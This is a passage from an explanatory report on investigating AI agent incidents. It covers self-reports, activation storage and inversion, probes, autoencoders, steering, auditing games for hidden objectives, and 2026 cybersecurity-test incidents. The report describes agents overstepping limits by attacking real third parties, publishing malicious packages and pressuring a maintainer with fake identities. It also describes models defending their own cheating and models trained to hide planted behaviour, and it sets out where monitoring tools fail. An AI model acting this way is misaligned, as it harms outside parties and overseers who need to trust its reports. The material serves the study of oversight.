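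Critics can answer that the wording of a question often shapes the explanation. The day before Lemkin discovered the deletion, the agent had written an apology email at his request. If that apology was still in its context, the agent was likely to keep blaming itself, whatever had caused the deletion. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit mistakes is a bad idea. The motives Kimi K2.5 gave in the funding-email tests also changed with the form of the question.

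Investigators can reduce this problem by asking neutrally, changing the order of the possible causes, and repeating the question in separate copies of the same context. If the answers agree, the explanation is stable, but it may still be false, since a model can invent the same plausible story every time.

Training can also favour answers that make a model look good. Kimi K2 Thinking tended to defend its own cheating straight after a run, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the model wanted to protect itself, because it could have carried the justification over from its earlier reasoning. The agent in Lemkin's case readily accepted blame and may have had the opposite bias, so an admission isn't automatically more reliable than a denial.

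### What a self-report can support

Without other evidence, an agent's self-report can give investigators a hypothesis to test and factual claims to check. If the agent says a backup no longer exists, for example, they should look for the backup. They shouldn't report the agent's stated motive as the cause of its action.

Suppose the purchasing agent, in a rebuilt context, writes that it accepted new bank details from an email because payment was due within the hour. The earlier replays show that this kind of email strongly affects the agent's payments in that context, so the self-report correctly identified an influence. But the replays haven't confirmed that the deadline mattered. To test that, the investigators must run the replay again with the email but without the deadline.

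Replays can also show how much weight to give a self-report that survived from the original run. Suppose an employee asked the agent about the payment immediately afterwards, and a chat log shows that the agent blamed an email with new bank details. The investigators asked the agent the same question at the end of many replays that led to a wrong payment. The agent blamed such an email in 80% of the replays that contained one and in 40% of those that did not.

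The surviving answer is then twice as likely if the email arrived than if it didn't. Given the mail server's log and the payment, the probability of an altered email was already 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. Doubling the odds gives 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the agent had blamed an email equally often in both sets of replays, its answer would have left the probability at 60%, however convincing it sounded.

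## How are an agent's stored activations read?

Investigators can often recompute an agent's activations instead of storing them. Activations are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that each layer of a language model produces for each token. If the exact tokens and the model checkpoint are still available, running the model over the text once reproduces every vector the agent computed, apart from small rounding differences.

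Storing activations matters when the tokens are lost. The purchasing company no longer has the emails, so it can't recompute the activations the agent had after reading them. If someone had saved those activations, they might now be the only record of what the agent read.

### What storage costs

Take a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. At two bytes per number, each token needs

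$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.3 \text{ million bytes}$$

The activations for a 100,000-token context therefore take up 131 GB, although its text would fit in about half a megabyte. Keeping only one layer reduces this to 1.6 GB. An operator with 1,000 such runs a day would add 131 TB daily if it stored all layers and 1.6 TB if it stored one.

Providers' caches hold vectors calculated from the activations at every layer, but the caches are short-lived, and none of the retention terms described earlier offers customers a longer-lasting archive.

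Privacy is another obstacle. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that anyone who stores activations is in effect storing the user's text and should protect it accordingly. If a company deletes its emails but keeps the activations from a model that processed them, the emails might still be recoverable.

### Recovering the text

That argument rests on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that language models are "almost surely" injective. This means that two different prompts produce different final-layer vectors at their last token, with zero probability of an exception.

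The proof covers models that compute each token's activations only from the text up to that token, which is the standard design. It assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, and components that are real-analytic (a strict form of smoothness). The model's initial weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

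To see how it works, take two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and measure the distance between their last vectors $\mathbf{r}$ as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \|\mathbf{r}(s;\theta) - \mathbf{r}(s';\theta)\|^2$$

Because the components are smooth, $h$ is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent can't move randomly chosen weights onto the thin set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found none with the same vector.

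Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right. Someone who knows the first $t-1$ tokens can try candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the stored vector:

$$\|\mathbf{h}_t(\text{known tokens} + v) - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_t\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $v$ is the candidate token, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_t$ is the stored vector and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The method uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It still works if noise, such as small rounding differences, has shifted each stored vector by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

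SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. Each prompt was 20 tokens long and took 28 seconds on average. On a compressed version of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly but took about nine minutes each. At that speed, a 500-token email would take nearly eight hours and a 100,000-token context about two months. The purchasing company still has the system prompt, so it could start from the first missing token.

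Investigators without the original text also need a way to tell whether they have recovered it correctly. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower method on ten-token GPT-2 prompts. They ran each recovered token through the model and measured how far the result was from the stored vector. Correct recoveries had almost no error, while a wrong token raised the error sharply and caused errors in the tokens after it. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect recoveries than for correct ones.

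Von Strauss (2025) later noted, in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, that the guarantee applies to an idealised model with real-valued weights. The proof doesn't cover actual training, which uses limited precision and often clips large updates. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, different prompts never produced identical vectors at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits. The vectors for the hardest prompts to tell apart also became closer as contexts grew longer. A company that compressed its archive to 4 bits would save three quarters of the space but might make some texts impossible to distinguish.

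*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes the limits of finite precision and sketches how to extend the proof to a model's output probabilities. So in principle, a complete list of next-token probabilities could identify the context too. Customers who record only the probabilities of the most likely tokens wouldn't have the complete list.

### When only part of the archive survives

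SIPIT needs just one layer, but it needs that layer at every position:

| What survives from a 100,000-token context | Size | Recoverable text |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers at every position | 131 GB | All of it, in principle |
| One layer at every position | 1.6 GB | All of it, in principle |
| One layer at every second position | 0.8 GB | Uncertain, because the search has to try pairs of tokens |
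| One layer at the last position | 16 KB | The general topic at best |

In the third case, Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give some 16 billion possible pairs at each step. Recovering the prompt in the last row's case is possible in theory because the last vector is unique to its prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much text they could recover from a single vector. They trained a small network to convert the vector into input for another language model, which then wrote its best guess at the original text. The guesses preserved the topic better than the wording. From 16-token passages, the method recovered roughly half the words. For one small Llama model, the word-overlap score fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and 256.

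These errors would matter for an invoice. In one example, a passage about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards was reconstructed as one about 14 films submitted to the 80th. The purchasing company might learn from a single vector that an email concerned new bank details, but it could not rely on the reconstructed account number.

Recovery from a single vector also depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, wording and sentence structure were easiest to recover around layer 10, and names at layer 15. The best layer differed between models.

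### Linear probes

Investigators can also ask what an activation represents without recovering the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one thing chosen in advance. Researchers label a set of texts, for example by whether they contain altered bank details, and collect the model's activations on them. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

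is close to 1 for texts with altered details and close to 0 for the others. Here $h$ is the activation vector, and $w \cdot h$ multiplies each of its numbers by the matching weight and adds up the results. The output $p$ is an estimated probability.

A probe can detect the wrong thing. If all the altered emails in its training data were also urgent, it may have learned to detect urgency. It also gives a number for any input, however different from its training data. But its simple calculation leaves it less room to invent information than a method that writes sentences, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They add that probes may miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

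### The template lens

The template lens, or T-lens, needs no labelled examples. Anthropic used it in its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, where it gave only weak evidence about Claude Mythos 5. The tool starts from a large collection of text and averages the activations that come just before each word:

$$\mu_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations before the $n$ occurrences of word $w$. The lens then scores how closely a new activation resembles each average. If the measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, the score is

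$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{h \cdot \mu_w}{\|h\|\,\|\mu_w\|}$$

The T-lens outputs a score for each word, without the context a sentence would provide. A high score for "fraud" could mean that the agent suspected fraud, had dismissed the possibility, or had just read a company policy about it. When a natural language autoencoder, described below, gives a similar reading, Anthropic treats the T-lens result as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded the concept.

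### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, investigators choose what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, from unlabelled activations. It converts an activation into feature strengths $f$, then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

In the basic version, training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

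$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Each activation then becomes a short list of active features. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "bank details".

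A reading can go wrong because the label is too broad or mistaken, or because the dictionary has no feature for what matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this last problem when they examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits.

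### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input along with a question about them, such as "Does the model think it is being tested?" *Would this change your answer?* used one that could answer questions about any chosen stretch of a transcript.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Researchers might take activations from a conversation in which they had told the model to discuss quantum mechanics, then ask the oracle what the conversation is about. For a question $q$ with the correct answer $y$, training minimises

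$$-\log p(y \mid q, h)$$

so the oracle learns to give the correct answer a high probability. Some researchers first train it to reproduce the text that came before the activation.

The question itself can mislead the oracle by giving it material for a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable.

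An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and base its answer on that text, without detecting anything about the model's processing. This is a serious weakness when investigators already have the text, but even a rough reconstruction could be useful if they have lost it.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone.

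Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. They first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be representing at the end of each. Both parts of the autoencoder learned from these guesses. The researchers then trained the two parts together to minimise the average reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's paragraph and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. They report the quality of the reconstruction as

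$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average would score 0. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used the small model Qwen2.5-7B and replaced the initial guesses with deliberately false ones. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, nearly as high as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, although a language model judged 99.3% of its claims implausible. Only 7.6% of the normally trained one's claims were judged plausible. A few correct details, such as the last word of the text, may be enough for a good reconstruction.

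Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% about names and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the paragraphs for themes and trust a claim more when it recurs at several nearby tokens.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether verbalizers merely reconstruct the text. They used copies of four open-weight models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the copies of each model identical prompts that contained none of these words. The verbalizer output a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from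 the activations.

The researchers had not retrained the verbalizers for these copies, so an investigator may be able to use an existing verbalizer on a customised version of a model. With a closed model, the investigator would still need the provider's help.

The layer matters here too. In the Haiku 3.5 case, the output of an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the flaws in the scoring system. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often named individual habits but not the idea behind them. Investigators could therefore have a complete archive of the wrong layer's activations and still lack the information they need.

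### Two readings of the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing company's software had saved one layer's activations at the last token before each tool call. Each saved vector would take up only 16 KB. The company couldn't recover the email from a vector, but it could apply a probe to it.

The investigators train the probe on the activation just before the payment, using replays with and without an altered email. They then test it on new replays that ended in the wrong payment. The probe flags 90% of the replays with an altered email and 5% of those without one. It also flags the saved vector.

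That result is 18 times as likely if such an email arrived than if none did. Based on the mail server's log and the payment, the odds were already 3 to 2, so they become 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. This assumes the real email resembled the ones the investigators invented. The investigators should also test the probe on ordinary emails of the same length and tone, in case it has learned to detect length or tone instead.

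The investigators also give the saved vector to a natural language autoencoder, which outputs a description of a supplier called Northgate that has changed banks and a payment due today. The change of bank is a theme worth pursuing, but the autoencoder could easily have invented the name, so they search the mail server's log for other evidence of it.

They can also test the autoencoder's descriptions on replays. If the descriptions mention a change of bank in 70% of wrong-payment replays with an altered email and 20% of those without one, that mention has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. They shouldn't multiply this by the probe's ratio of 18 as if the two were independent, because both tools read the same vector and could be wrong for the same reason.

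In the actual case, the company saved no activations. If it had access to the model's internals, it could still apply both tools to its replays. But the readings, like a self-report from a rebuilt context, would not show whether an altered email had arrived.

### Before or after the action

A reading also depends on which token it comes from. The activations at one token determine the next, so those that produced the start of a payment call are at the token just before it. Every later activation can also reflect the payment itself:

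| Token | What the model has processed | What a reading can show |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the email | The email and everything before it | How the model represented the email |
| Last token before the payment call | Everything up to the decision to call the tool | What it represented when it chose to pay |
| Last token before the account number | The start of the payment call | What it represented when it began to write the number |
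| First token after the payment result | The payment and its result | How it represented what it had done |

If a reading from the last row mentions a payment to the wrong account, the model may have detected the error only after the payment. The reading therefore doesn't establish that the agent knowingly paid the wrong account.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it to do some arithmetic with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, not before it. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

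Activations at earlier tokens can be more revealing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. These results led the researchers to look for a cause in the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies.

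Reading the activation at every token is often impractical. Anthropic's autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Torrielli and colleagues looked for a way to choose positions with less computation, using 4.7 million descriptions from tests involving planted instructions or concealment. On three of their four datasets, reading the best 5% of positions found a description of the threat 95.8% as often as reading all of them.

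The best guide to those positions was usually where a token fell in the conversation's layout, such as in the user's message or in the markers before the reply. In one dataset, descriptions mentioned the threat 13 to 66 times as often inside a planted instruction as outside it. But a description from inside the instruction shows only that the model processed the instruction, not that it later acted on it. To study the action, investigators should also read the activations at the tokens just before it.

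Finding nothing at a sample of tokens is weak evidence that nothing was there. In one test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it suspected it was being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to read 50 random tokens from each response, and it detected this suspicion less often than the model wrote it down. Even at tokens right beside the written remark, the autoencoder's descriptions could omit the suspicion.

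## Do activation readings explain why the agent acted?

In the hypothetical where the purchasing company had saved one activation vector, a probe raised the probability of an altered email to 96%. This is evidence about what the agent had read, but it doesn't show that the email caused the agent to pay the wrong account. The agent pays the right account in 40% of replays with such an email in its context, and the probe might flag those runs too.

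The company's replays showed that if the email arrived, there is an 83% to 100% chance that the payment depended on it. If that chance is the same whatever the probe's result, the probability that the email arrived and the payment depended on it is between 80% and 96%.

Other readings are harder to check this way. Suppose an autoencoder's description of the vector mentions a suspicion of fraud. Investigators can't simply delete a suspicion from a replay as they could an email, so they may be tempted to treat the reading itself as the explanation.

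### Can a reading predict what an edit would do?

*Would this change your answer?* tested activation-reading tools on causal questions whose answers the researchers could measure. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of which come from real conversations with chatbots. A language model flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. An independent language-model judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

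In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly described "max" as the upper limit of the output. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and false if it was at most 15. Other models, called predictors, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

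The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
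| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and both autoencoders made Gemini perform clearly worse. The tools also gave no benefit with a second target model or with more queries. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings, without success.

### Why the tools didn't help

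The predictors did use the tools' output. Depending on the tool, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on roughly 8% to 16% of claims. With the natural language autoencoder, most of these changes were to "no effect", and Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The readings usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the link for only three. Vaguer hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript showed. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by 0.001.

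A plausible reading can also point to the wrong cause. In a task about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that the default mattered from 56% to 32%. If the purchasing agent had copied an account number from an unrelated field, a reading about a familiar supplier could mislead investigators in the same way.

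The blog version of *Would this change your answer?* gives two reasons not to generalise too far from its results. The test is a proxy, because it covers cases where anyone who can run the model could try the edit, while investigators most need these tools when no clean edit exists. Most of the behaviours tested were also simple, and a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer internal representation.

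Anthropic often uses these tools to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. The researchers point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permission otherwise, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies Anthropic publishes with its models lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

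Supporters of these tools often argue that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting explanations that investigators can then test. The researchers checked this on four case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the unexpected replies in Russian. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the autoencoder's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Asking a model for possible causes takes far fewer resources than training an autoencoder, so investigators should probably start there.

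### Training models to predict their own responses

The same experiments were more useful as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to read one of their own responses and say whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

Both models improved in settings they were not trained on. In one test, the user added an opinion to moral questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% where it had not. The larger model still gave that answer too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

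This doesn't seem to come from special access to their own workings, because a different model trained on the same records predicted the target's behaviour just as well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of small models, but in the narrower setting of planted hints.

Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

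### What if the transcript is missing?

Every predictor in CHIVE had the transcript, so recovering the transcript's contents did not improve a tool's score. An investigator without a transcript needs a tool that can recover them. There seems to be no published test in which investigators had to explain an agent's action using its stored activations but no transcript, though a few experiments come close.

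*LatentQA* describes an activation oracle that its developers tested on uncovering hidden system prompts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined where such tools' answers come from. They trained a model to rebuild the input text from one layer's activations in a small Llama model. They gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary model and asked it factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The ordinary model answered 42% to 82% correctly, depending on the type of question, while a tool that read the activations directly answered 41% to 84% correctly.

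So saved activations can stand in for some of the missing text, but the reading tool may also fill gaps with its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained a model on invented facts about invented people, tools that hadn't been trained on those facts got none of them right. When they instead trained only the tools on the facts, the tools still gave the "correct" answers 12% to 50% of the time, although the model's activations couldn't have contained them. A tool trained on a lot of text about invoice fraud could similarly turn a vague reading about a supplier into a typical fraud story.

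*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a small experiment by Sood, comes closer to addressing the causal question. Two models answered survey questions with and without pressure, such as a user's stated preference, to choose a particular option. An autoencoder described the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A simple classifier then received only those descriptions as input.

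It identified the coming answer almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.98. Where Sood could measure the direction of the pressure, the classifier scored 0.81 and 0.92. But it scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on whether the pressure had changed the answer. In one condition, a linear probe scored 0.765 on this last question using the same activations, compared with 0.577 for the descriptions. The activations therefore held information about the effect of the pressure that the autoencoder left out. (Scores were higher on a separate dataset, but it had only 32 distinct claims, so repeated wording may have helped the classifier.)

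Sood also added a statement to each description about whether the pressure had worked. True statements didn't help the autoencoder rebuild the activation any more than false ones did, so its training probably didn't reward describing such effects. Investigators with a specific causal question may therefore do better to train a probe on replays where they know the answer.

### Finding behaviour that researchers planted

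Activation-reading tools have done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden trait and auditors try to find it. In one early game, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a later game in which an automated auditor examined the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that added chocolate to recipes. The auditor found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the model's training data, and in less than 3% with other tools.

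In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a broader range of models. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per attempt.

The effect of tools that read or changed activations depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With milder training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but left it at about 34% for models that had learned it from example conversations. With tougher training against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

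Methods that needed no access to activations did best. The most successful one had another model write many varied openings for the target to complete. It succeeded in 58.0% of attempts across all the models, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat. For one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, success rose from 1 attempt in 16 with chat alone to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two methods that had no access to activations.

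*Would this change your answer?* suggests that the tools help more in these games than in CHIVE because narrow training can leave ideas in a model's activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. One example is the secret word in a guessing game that Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* used as a test. An auditor can look for ideas that don't fit the prompt, but when an ordinary behaviour comes from something in the prompt, there is no such idea to find. An investigator without the transcript also can't tell which ideas were absent from the prompt.

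### Turning a reading into a causal test

To test whether a representation affected an action, investigators can change it and see whether the action changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes activation patching as substituting part of a network's activity at an intermediate layer. The effect on an action $a$ is

$$\Delta_h = P(a \mid h \leftarrow h') - P(a \mid h)$$

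where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ is its replacement from another run.

The purchasing company could take a replay with an ordinary email, insert activations from a matching replay with an altered email, and resample the agent's next steps. If wrong payments rose from 10% to 50%, the inserted activations would account for 40 of the 50 percentage points attributed to the altered email. The company could also insert activations from the ordinary-email replay into the altered-email replay, to test whether removing the representation prevents the mistake.

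Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying a whole layer's activations at every token has exactly the same effect as swapping the entire input, provided the two inputs have the same length, so this test can't show which part of the input mattered. When two versions of a film review differed in two words, copying the early activations at either word alone moved the model's answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

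Steering is a related method that pushes the activation in a chosen direction:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained directions by editing their autoencoder's descriptions of activations. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and steered with the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

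That might have happened only because the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered at a single token, odd answers became more common than when they steered in a random direction. The result is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

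CHIVE excluded patching and steering because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Its negative result therefore applies only to reading activations.

If the purchasing company had access to the model's internals and had saved the original vector from just before the payment call, it could insert that vector into replays without an altered email. A rise in wrong payments would suggest that the vector encoded something that pushed the agent towards the mistake. If nothing changed, the company would learn little, because the agent could still draw on its unaltered activations at other tokens.

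### Interventions that create their own effect

An intervention can produce the expected action through a route the model never uses in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2023 for interventions that change only part of an activation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) calls this activating a "dormant pathway".

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first records whether the supplier changed banks, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second would trigger a wrong payment if it were nonzero, but it is always zero on real inputs. The activation is $(0,0)$ after an ordinary email and $(1,0)$ after an altered one, so copying the whole activation from one run to the other doesn't change the payment.

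Now suppose a search for "the direction that represents the bank change" settles on an equal mixture of the two numbers, $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Copying only the component along $d$ gives

$$(0,0) + d\,\big(d \cdot (1,0)\big) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right)$$

The number that triggers a wrong payment has risen from zero to one half. The intervention may change the payment, even though the bank change did not influence the original action.

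Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the result with the effect of copying the whole activation, which would expose this error. They studied methods that learn which part of an activation to copy. On one benchmark, copying the learned part typically had two to three times the effect of copying the whole. Training the method to match the network's natural effect, instead of rewarding it for a larger one, removed most of the excess.

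Researchers have disagreed about how often dormant pathways matter. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways that stayed dormant on every test prompt in four language models, and could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", learned interventions mostly worked through the planted pathways. For the three more easily detectable kinds of pathway, this was true of 81% to 100% of successes.

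Checking whether an altered activation looked unusual didn't reliably expose these false successes. Liu and Chen did better by forcing later parts of the network into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This worked less well when each part of the pathway was already within its normal range.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of such a pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the method from using the directions that normally carried the answer. The danger may be much larger when an algorithm searches for whatever produces the desired action than when researchers apply a simple patch, where it may be small.

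### Explanations that fit too easily

A method that is too flexible can succeed without revealing much about the network. Liu and Chen cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that sufficiently flexible maps between activations and the steps of an algorithm can match any network to any algorithm. The same network could then appear to support incompatible explanations. For example, one map might show the purchasing agent comparing account numbers, while another shows it following the most recent email. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, and suggested that the maps may learn the task.

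A sensible label for a feature also doesn't prove that the model has learned to use the concept. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on standard automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. They probably reflected patterns in the input text.

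Investigators can check for this by comparing a tool's output on replays with and without the suspected email, and by applying the tool to a randomised copy of the model.

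## What did investigators establish about real incidents in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers attacked real people and companies during cybersecurity tests. Investigators tried to explain these attacks using most of the methods described so far. Because nobody had planted the behaviour, they had no known cause to check their explanations against. Their work shows what the methods can find in a real case, but not how often the methods are right.

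The agents were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These were the most serious acts:

- At Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed, then used login details that one of them leaked to enter a company's database.
- An unnamed Anthropic research model broke into a system belonging to an unrelated third party.
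- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine after trying and failing to abandon its task.
- In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.
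- At OpenAI, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic investigated the first four cases itself, though it looked at the Opus 4.6 case only briefly. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI later studied the most serious case in depth, and METR examined the attack on Hugging Face.

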